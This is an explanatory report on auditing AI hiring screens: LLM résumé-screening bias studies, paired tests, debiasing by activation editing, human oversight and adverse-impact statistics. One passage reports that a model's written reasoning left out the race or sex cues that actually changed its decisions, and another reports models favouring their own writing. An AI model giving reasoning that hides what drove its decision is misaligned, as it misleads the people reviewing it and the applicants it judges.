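Reweighting, penalties and searches can only find the best combination of the model's existing inputs. Adding a new measure can shift the whole trade-off curve, giving the employer a smaller gap in outcomes at the same validity.

In *Reducing Adverse Impact by Hiring on Vocational Interests*, Wee, Newman and colleagues (2025) used averages from earlier research and found two sets of cases in which selecting people by the kinds of work they like or dislike could improve diversity with no loss of validity. In one, the job involves social tasks, such as helping or teaching, or conventional tasks, such as keeping records, and the employer favours people who enjoy those tasks. In the other, the employer favours people who dislike realistic (hands-on), investigative or artistic work, and that dislike is relevant to the job.

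Requiring relevance limits how many employers can use this. A care home can easily explain why it wants people who enjoy helping others, but an employer would find it harder to explain to a rejected applicant why it preferred people who dislike art. An employer should also check the estimates in its own applicant pool, because they come from published averages. A measure won't shift the trade-off curve there if it adds nothing to validity or has a larger group difference than expected.

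Existing applications may also contain unused information. Campion points to a study by Campion, Campion, Johnson and co-authors (2024) in which software scored applicants' descriptions of their past experience. The scores captured skills that the employer's other measures had missed, improved the prediction of job performance, and reduced adverse impact. Campion knows of no other study in which machine learning has both improved prediction and reduced adverse impact.

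## Instructing language models and human reviewers

An employer that screens applicants with a general language model writes instructions in ordinary words instead of setting weights or tuning a penalty. The whole specification can be a few sentences long, sent with a job posting and a résumé. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. The instruction gave no criteria, description of a good candidate or cutoff.

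Different models fill those gaps differently. For the same postings and profiles, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates and GPT-oss-120b advanced 13%. Switching models can therefore change an employer's selectivity, and with it the impact ratio, even if the specification stays the same. A single model's cutoff may also be unstable. In a second test, which used the same instruction but varied sex as well as race, GPT-oss-120b advanced 45%. Gao and colleagues don't explain the increase.

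There may be no validation study either. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general models as supplied, and find it unclear whether the developers offer any evidence of validity that outsiders can check. The fourteen models in Gao's study came from only eight developers. If many employers use the same model, an applicant it rejects for one employer can be rejected by the others too, as could happen with stored pymetrics results.

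Castleman and colleagues built a partial substitute for validation. They had language models use 186 real job descriptions to write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, a stronger version with one to three preferred qualifications added, and a weaker version with one to three required ones removed. A sound screener should always pick the stronger résumé in each pair. When the two differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 90% of pairs, GPT-5 in about 87% and Llama 3.3 70B in about 47%. With a difference of three, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 reached at least 98%. Most errors were failures to choose either résumé. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy averaged 9 points lower.

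These percentages measure how well a model matches a résumé to a job description. They aren't validity coefficients (*r*), because nobody measured the candidates' job performance. If the description requires a degree the work doesn't need, a model can score perfectly on this test while rejecting people who could do the job.

### What a paired-résumé test measures

Researchers test these systems for bias mainly with a method that labour economists developed to study human employers. They submit two applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and compare the responses. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

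Only the pairs that get different answers carry information about the gap. Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the White candidate in 953 of them and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain such an imbalance, they used McNemar's test,

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

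where *b* and *c* are the two counts. The result here is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Since everything else in each pair is identical, the name must have caused the imbalance. But a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex, so testers use many names for each group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

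The test shows whether a system treats similar candidates the same way. It doesn't measure validity, since a model that advanced everyone would pass. It also doesn't measure outcomes in a real applicant pool, where the groups' qualifications may differ. For example, a filter that ranks people only by years of experience would pass because it ignores names. But with the published Black–White *d* of 0.49 for experience, its impact ratio would be about 0.46 at a cutoff that passes 20% of the higher-scoring group.

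A statistically clear gap in a paired test can be small by the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points gives an impact ratio of about 0.98 because it advanced nearly everyone. Claude 3 Haiku advanced 25% of candidates and favoured women by 5.8 percentage points, which gives men a ratio of about 0.79 despite identical qualifications.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

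The best-known early study, by Wilson and Caliskan in 2024, tested three embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. A University of Washington summary reports that the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These figures are shares of comparisons, so they don't measure the gap in selection rates. Shortening the résumés to a name and job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2%, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, so people with little work history may be the most exposed to this bias.

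An and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern when they had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. The study's preprint, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that both Black and White women had the advantage. The effects were small, at 1 to 2%, and the preprint notes that the experiment tested the model at only one point in its development.

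Gao's study covers fourteen models released from May 2023 to April 2026, and the table shows eight of them. Positive gaps favour White or male candidates, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could easily explain. The "answers differ" column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the model advanced only one of the two candidates.

| Model | Released | Candidates advanced (race test) | White–Black gap, points | Answers differ | Male–female gap, points |
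|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
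| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

No tested model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male candidates, and most favoured Black and female ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the older bias and then moved towards neutrality. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence about 2023 comes from one model. They also switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family, so employers that let a model reason first may get different results.

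Names can affect a model's answers even when the average gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b's answers differed in 11.7% of pairs, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since a language model can answer identical requests differently. An auditor can measure that variation by submitting the same résumé twice. Any changes beyond that level mean that individual applicants win or lose because of their names.

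In November 2026, Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction, using five models, most of them older. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked each model to estimate a salary both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

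Their male and female versions differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the résumés described people.

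### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model explains some of the disagreement, but GPT-4o-mini gave opposite results in the two 2026 studies, advancing women more often in Gao's test and estimating higher salaries for men in Keita's. The studies measured different outputs and used different cues, so neither shows how the model behaves in general. A medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), reports that Tonneau and co-authors ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group can change the size and even the direction of the measured bias.

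The answer format alone can create an apparent gap between groups. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine open-weight models to compare résumés with different cultural cues. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly picked whichever candidate was presented first, and the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

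This doesn't make every forced-choice result an error. An employer with one interview slot must choose, and a model that breaks ties by position will give the slot to the person listed first. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order and still found that most models picked White men least often among equally qualified candidates, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences. Models also differed when allowed to abstain. For software jobs, GPT-5 correctly declined to choose between equal candidates in 98% of pairs, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 8B.

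Studies that make many comparisons will find some demographic gaps by chance. In a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, none of 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics.

Different measures can also disagree about the same system. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, illustrated a testing method with 100 base candidates and ten treatments. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance, but two ranking measures produced borderline warnings. One of the warnings was for the neutral version, which contained no demographic signal, so that warning can't be evidence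 of bias.

The specification an employer tests therefore has to include the exact model version, the full prompt, any company text, the answer format and the rule for ties. A result from one combination is weak evidence about another, so the employer should repeat the test when any part changes.

### When the model has also written the résumé

Applicants now use language models to write the résumés that employers' models read. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new summaries for 2,245 résumés written before such tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one for the same person.

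After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67 to 82% in the larger models. This is the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one, so at 82% it picks its own about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The three models they checked against human judges picked their own summaries even when the judges thought the human version was better. In simulated shortlisting across 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

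Comparing selection rates by race and sex would reveal this problem only if the groups used writing tools at different rates. Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore whether a person or a machine had written the text. In the second, they added two small models with little self-preference and took a majority vote of the three. The last column below is a benchmark calculated by replacing both small models with coin flips.

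| Evaluating model | Original self-preference | With instruction | With majority vote | With two coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

Voting with coins also halves any preference, because the coins often outvote the large model, so most of the vote's improvement could come from added randomness. Before adopting the vote, an employer should check that it still picks the better-qualified candidate.

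### Anti-bias instructions, removed names and edited activations

The easiest remedy for demographic bias is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the gaps between demographic groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

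Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With Meta's company description, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. Since the realistic tests all included an anti-bias instruction, they can't show whether that instruction contributed to the reversal.

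Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. The model's written reasoning in these cases never mentioned race or sex, so a reviewer reading it would have seen only ordinary comments about qualifications.

Even without a name, a résumé can reveal an applicant's background through other details. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés without names for professional jobs in Sydney. All listed the same language skills, and only the section on community activities and interests varied. Models identified the intended cultural background 75.7% of the time overall and every time when the cues were explicit. With subtle cues, the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models.

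That information had no detectable effect on screening. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The yes/no shortlisting test was less informative because most models advanced every candidate. Karvonen and Marks did find an effect in a harder setting. With Meta's description in the prompt, models reading anonymised résumés favoured candidates affiliated with the historically Black institutions Howard University or Morehouse College over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. An employer that removes names should therefore still run paired tests on the remaining clues.

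The most effective remedy in these studies changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and Marks compared average activations for otherwise similar prompts about Black and White candidates, and about men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction that tracks race or sex. During screening, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

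*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction with its length set to 1, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the groups. If the two groups average 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, and the edit moves an applicant at 2.8 to 2 without changing anything at right angles to that direction.

Editing the activations of four open models usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked for the college affiliations, although the researchers had calculated the directions from a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The researchers didn't measure how the edits affected predictions of job performance. To use this method, an employer also needs access to the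 model's activations, which open-weight models allow but ordinary commercial services generally don't.

None of these remedies guarantees similar pass rates. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) gave every person the advantaged group's values for protected traits and their close proxies, then rescored everyone. Barach then corrected the decisions that changed, which raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because the remaining inputs still differed between groups. The study used census and criminal-justice data, but the same would happen in hiring whenever relevant qualifications differ on average between groups.

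### What people do with a recommendation

Many employers rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés, all from male candidates, and pick three to interview. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the direction and strength of its racial bias.

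Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched or contradicted common stereotypes, and experience of hiring made no difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor could be vulnerable to them.

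TechRepublic's headline overstates this result by claiming that recruiters follow biased recommendations 90% of the time. That figure was the upper end of the range, and not all the participants were recruiters. The researchers had also matched the candidates' qualifications, so participants gave up no quality by following the advice. The experiment shows that people will let a biased system choose between equally qualified candidates, but not how often they would accept a clearly weaker one.

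One intervention that helped was an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations. Participants who took it before screening were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype for the job. Other evidence is mixed on whether people amplify or reduce an algorithm's bias. Wilson and colleagues include Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) in that evidence.

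Reordering a list isn't a reliable fix either. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked online participants to shortlist one or three people from lists of 10 or 20 for ten jobs in Western Europe. They varied the ranking and whether candidates' names, employers and education looked European, then compared how prominently each group appeared in the list with how often participants shortlisted its members. They also interviewed 12 professional recruiters.

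Giving groups equal prominence did not necessarily lead recruiters to shortlist them equally. A list might alternate between European and non-European candidates, but a recruiter who skips unfamiliar universities could still shortlist only Europeans. According to Fabris and colleagues, *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), an earlier experiment with 1,079 participants, found that fair ranking can help under-represented candidates. The effect of fair ranking depends on the task, the display and the people choosing, so an employer has to measure the shortlist as well as the ranking.

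### Writing human oversight into the specification

A requirement that a person make the final decision is too vague to be a safeguard. If reviewers see only applicants the model recommends, they can reject some but can't reinstate anyone it wrongly screened out. The specification should therefore require that reviewers also see some of the applications the model rejects.

Reviewers can't detect a small gap in rejection rates between groups by reading résumés one at a time. A gap of 2 percentage points means two extra rejections per 100 applicants, and each rejection may look reasonable. Finding the pattern requires paired tests or group statistics, which the employer has to collect separately.

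Software could direct reviewers to the most doubtful cases. In Barach's test on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that his method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed because of their protected traits, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group. The test favoured the method, because the same substitution of traits was used to define harm and to rank the cases. In real hiring, the method would miss any proxy that nobody had listed.

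Wilson's participants chose evenly when they saw no advice, which suggests having reviewers record their own choice before they see the model's. The experiment didn't test that order, though, and field experiments show that unaided employers also discriminate. An employer could test both orders on matched résumés and include some cases in which the model recommends a plainly weaker candidate. The share of those recommendations that reviewers overturn would show whether their oversight works.

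That check is especially important when reviewers' decisions become training data. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* is set at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters' feedback on recommended candidates helped train the recommendation algorithm. If reviewers mostly accept biased recommendations, the next version of such a system will learn from their agreement as though it were independent evidence.

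## Measuring group outcomes in use

An employer has to calculate selection rates among real applicants from its own records, because paired-résumé tests don't measure them. The results can change completely depending on how the employer groups those records.

### Choices before the arithmetic

The employer first picks a step where applicants drop out, such as the software's recommendation or the invitation to interview. Comparing only applications with final hires can miss a skewed early step, as in *Connecticut v. Teal*, so measuring every step separately and then the whole process is safer.

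The next step is to choose whether to measure outcomes for one position, one employer or all of a vendor's clients. A single position is usually the best starting point because everyone who applied faced the same model and cutoff. The *Uniform Guidelines* also assess outcomes job by job, but the statistical reasons for measuring by position would remain if the EEOC rescinded the guidelines.

The groups should include each race and sex, and combinations such as Black women where there are enough applicants. The employer should also count the people who declined to give their race or sex, because a rate based on only a third of applicants may not describe the rest.

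A longer measurement period gives a larger sample, but it should not span a change of model or cutoff, because the result would mix outcomes from two systems. Someone who applies ten times creates ten records that are likely to have similar results, so the employer should check whether a few frequent applicants account for a gap between groups.

### Testing one position, then hundreds

With these choices made, the employer calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio. The usual check for chance is the two-proportion z-test. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the higher and lower selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined, then

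*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if the groups had the same underlying rate. If they did, a *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

For example, 240 of 400 White applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%) pass the screen for one position. The impact ratio is 0.75, *p* is 0.57 and the denominator is 0.055, so *z* is 2.7 and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If another position has a fifth as many applicants, and 48 of 80 White applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants pass, the ratio is the same but *z* is only 1.2.

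A large disparity can go undetected when a position has few applicants. With 200 White applicants, 120 of whom pass, and 20 Black applicants, the gap is statistically significant only if seven or fewer Black applicants pass, which is an impact ratio of 0.58 or lower. Fisher's exact test is more accurate than the z-test for very small groups, but it can't make up for the lack of data.

Large employers also get false alarms. If a company tests 200 positions for disparities and none has a real one, about five will still show a statistically significant shortfall for any given group. When there are several groups, comparing each with whichever happened to do best, as the four-fifths rule requires, produces somewhat more false alarms.

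The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits false alarms. The employer converts each *z* into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the p-value at rank *i* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, finds the last one at or below its threshold, and flags that gap and every gap ranked before it.

With five positions, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.024, 0.041 and 0.20, the procedure flags the first three. Without the correction, the fourth would be flagged too. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions flagged this way should be false alarms, though the correction also misses some real disparities. An employer looking for models to re-examine could reasonably start from the uncorrected list, because a false alarm would lead only to a closer look.

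### How pooling misleads

Combining positions gives a larger sample but can hide a disparity. Suppose two jobs each receive 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled selection rates are equal. A rejected applicant from group B gains nothing because hiring for a different job favoured other members of the group.

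Pooling results across positions can also create a disparity that no single position has. If the pass rate is 80% for both groups in one job and 20% for both in another, and 80 of group A's 100 applicants choose the first job while 80 of group B's 100 choose the second, the pooled pass rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, even though the groups have equal pass rates within each job. A pooled figure can therefore overstate or understate the disparity within positions.

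### The pymetrics results by position

In a published analysis of its own results, Pymetrics had combined applicants across positions and employers and found no gap large enough to draw legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap when they pooled the 4.2 million applications. They then tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

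| Group | Pooled pass rate (ratio) | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of group's applications that went to those positions | Share of group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% (0.90) | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 53.3% (0.91) | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
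| Hispanic | 56.8% (0.97) | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 58.3% (1.00) | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The last two columns use the corrected list. The correction removes most of the Hispanic results but leaves well over half of the Black and Asian ones. The White row is a useful check because the same method found few disparities there.

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants each, while the other 690 tested positions averaged at most about 170. This difference is probably partly statistical, because the same gap is easier to detect in a larger group. The true share of positions with adverse impact may therefore be higher than 10.6%, since some of the 690 could have similar gaps that the test had too little data to confirm.

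If Black applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one. The results were more worrying when race and sex were combined. 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. These comparisons involve more groups, and smaller ones, so the highest rate in each position is more likely to be partly due to chance.

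Several reports have confused these figures. Stanford HAI writes that 26% of Black and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but those are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are 30.7% and 18.5%. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, makes the same mistake for Black applicants, although the article gives both figures correctly. Stanford HAI also says the tools increase racial bias, but the study can't establish this because it has no data on how the same employers would have screened these applicants without pymetrics.

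In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers, Sarah Bana illustrates the effect of pooling with a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, which she says is roughly what they found. But the published results by occupation suggest that pooling diluted large gaps in some jobs with small gaps in others, more than it cancelled out gaps in opposite directions. In every occupational category, Black applicants had a lower average impact ratio than White applicants, from 0.94 against 0.95 in sales to 0.65 against 0.99 in architecture and engineering.

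Combining positions by occupation was enough to hide adverse impact in almost every field. Only architecture and engineering still had average ratios below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one in six tested positions had adverse impact against them. An employer that reports results by department could miss adverse impact in the same way.

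This happened even though pymetrics tried to reduce group gaps in every model before release. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained them this way during training. Bana guesses that playing styles still acted as proxies for race, and adds that the models learned from the play of clients' existing staff, who probably weren't very diverse. The applicants for a particular job may also have differed from the people in pymetrics' test data. Whatever the cause, a check before release didn't predict outcomes in use. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, didn't respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

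### Rejection by every employer

Adverse impact concerns groups. The study also measured systemic rejection, which happens when every position a person applies to turns them down.

Some systemic rejection is inevitable, so the researchers compared it with what independent decisions would produce. If an applicant applies to *k* positions with selection rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the independence baseline is

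(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ).

If three positions have pass rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, there is a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) that three different people, one picked at random from each position's applicants, would all fail.

Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% failed at all of them, compared with about 6% if each position independently rejected half of its applicants. Among those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all of them, compared with about 0.1% under the same assumption. The study's baseline instead used each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed figure was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications. However, only 522 applicants submitted exactly ten applications, so 4% is about 21 people, and 84% of applicants submitted only one.

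Two positions sometimes used the same model. Forty-two models served more than one employer, linking 142 pairs of employers, but few people applied to both employers in a pair. Most of the excess came from positions that used different models. These models all scored the applicant's single stored set of games, so models with similar weights produced similar results.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which covered 108 large US companies. They counted résumés that shared a name and other key characteristics as one applicant. The independence baseline fitted these data well. Of the applicants who applied to four jobs, 28.9% heard back from none, against a baseline of 33.3%. With ten jobs, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

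Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess may be a distinctive feature of screening by one vendor. They list several differences between the datasets, such as the experiment's focus on entry-level jobs, but the most important may be that Kline and co-authors made their résumés about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Any screen that measures something employers want will repeatedly pass strong applicants and fail weak ones, even if every employer uses a different vendor. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences between applicants.

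Even a valid score can do harm when several employers reuse it. In the earlier worked example, 37% of the capable people in the higher-scoring group failed a test with a validity of 0.4. Suppose four employers want the same kind of performance and use the same cutoff. If they share one score, the same 37% fail at all four. If each employer runs a separate test with the same validity and independent errors, a capable person who fails one test can still pass another, and fewer than 3% of the capable people fail at all four.

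### The simulated applications

Another explanation for systemic rejection is that some people apply only to unsuitable jobs. The researchers could test this because the models always give the same output for the same gameplay. They sampled 1,000 applicants, asked pymetrics to score them on 495 models, and got usable results for 939.

No applicant failed every model, and the one with the fewest recommendations received 52, or about 11%. But nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also built a more realistic set of models for each applicant. It contained the models that had actually scored the applicant, plus every model that shared at least one applicant with those. The added models raised the average set from 1.23 models to 145.

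The researchers then drew random models from each person's set. It took 25 models for the average rate of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models rejected people independently. Passing one of these models only gets an applicant into the pool that recruiters consider, so getting an interview would usually take more applications.

The figure of 25 is also an average across applicants, and some face much worse odds. If only 52 of the 495 models recommend an applicant, that person would still have about a 6% chance of failing all 25 models drawn at random from the full list. In practice, only 19 of the 3.4 million people in the data had applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions.

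### What the pymetrics data can't settle

The study covers one vendor with an unusual product. Its results don't reveal how often résumé software or language models have adverse impact.

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. The researchers expect this to make their totals too low, because they couldn't count affected applicants who didn't report their race or test positions where few people reported it. They are right about the totals, but missing answers could distort the rates in either direction. For example, if high-scoring Black applicants were less likely to report their race than other Black applicants, the measured gap would be too wide.

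A flagged position isn't necessarily a legal violation. An employer could defend a job-related model, and many of the positions were probably outside the United States. Only about 35% of applicants who gave their country listed the United States, and London was the most common city.

The study's largest gap is that it didn't measure validity. The researchers didn't know how well applicants would have performed or how accurately the models predicted performance, so they couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller disparity. The results are strong evidence that pooled audits can miss adverse impact, but weak evidence about whether these models were worse than the available alternatives.

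### A public employment agency, stage by stage

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers, whereas the pymetrics study examined one automated step at many employers. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit compared shortlisting rates between groups, using chi-square tests for large samples and Fisher's exact test for small ones. It also compared the candidates with the city's workforce.

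Overall, the results for women and men looked equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference wasn't significant. The shortlisting results looked different when the data were divided by type of job.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
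| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

The disadvantage was concentrated in full-time and better-paid work. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies that they were shortlisted at about 0.46 times the rate of men. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those for men. The difference favoured men in 15 of 20 sectors and was significant in 12 of them.

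People aged 55 and over were 15.6% of the city's workforce but absent from the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the dataset. Comparing the applicant pool with the local workforce can reveal such a gap, but an impact ratio can't, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

The evidence for some smaller groups is limited. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at a rate of 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men, but the 3.5% is based on 285 entries, of which about ten were shortlisted. The figures for candidates from outside the EU appear to contain an error. The audit reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of this group's 242 entries to employers, which would be less than one person.

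The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women, women's impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, so the lower overall rate doesn't explain the narrower gap. Combining all five years would hide both the large early gap and its later narrowing.

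The audit can't establish what caused any of these gaps. The data contain no qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24% of records lack the candidate's sex. TalentClue offers sex and age as search filters, but the agency didn't record whether analysts used them, which keywords they chose or whom the search left out. The platform's ranking method is secret. A gap at the shortlist could therefore come from the candidates' backgrounds, the software or the analyst. The tests also probably overstate statistical certainty, because they treat every pairing as a separate observation even though one candidate can appear many times.

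### Judging validity and outcomes together

Both datasets have the selective-labels problem, so neither can show whether a screen is rejecting people who would have done the job well. In Smith's interview, Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, because jobs may change faster than the algorithm.

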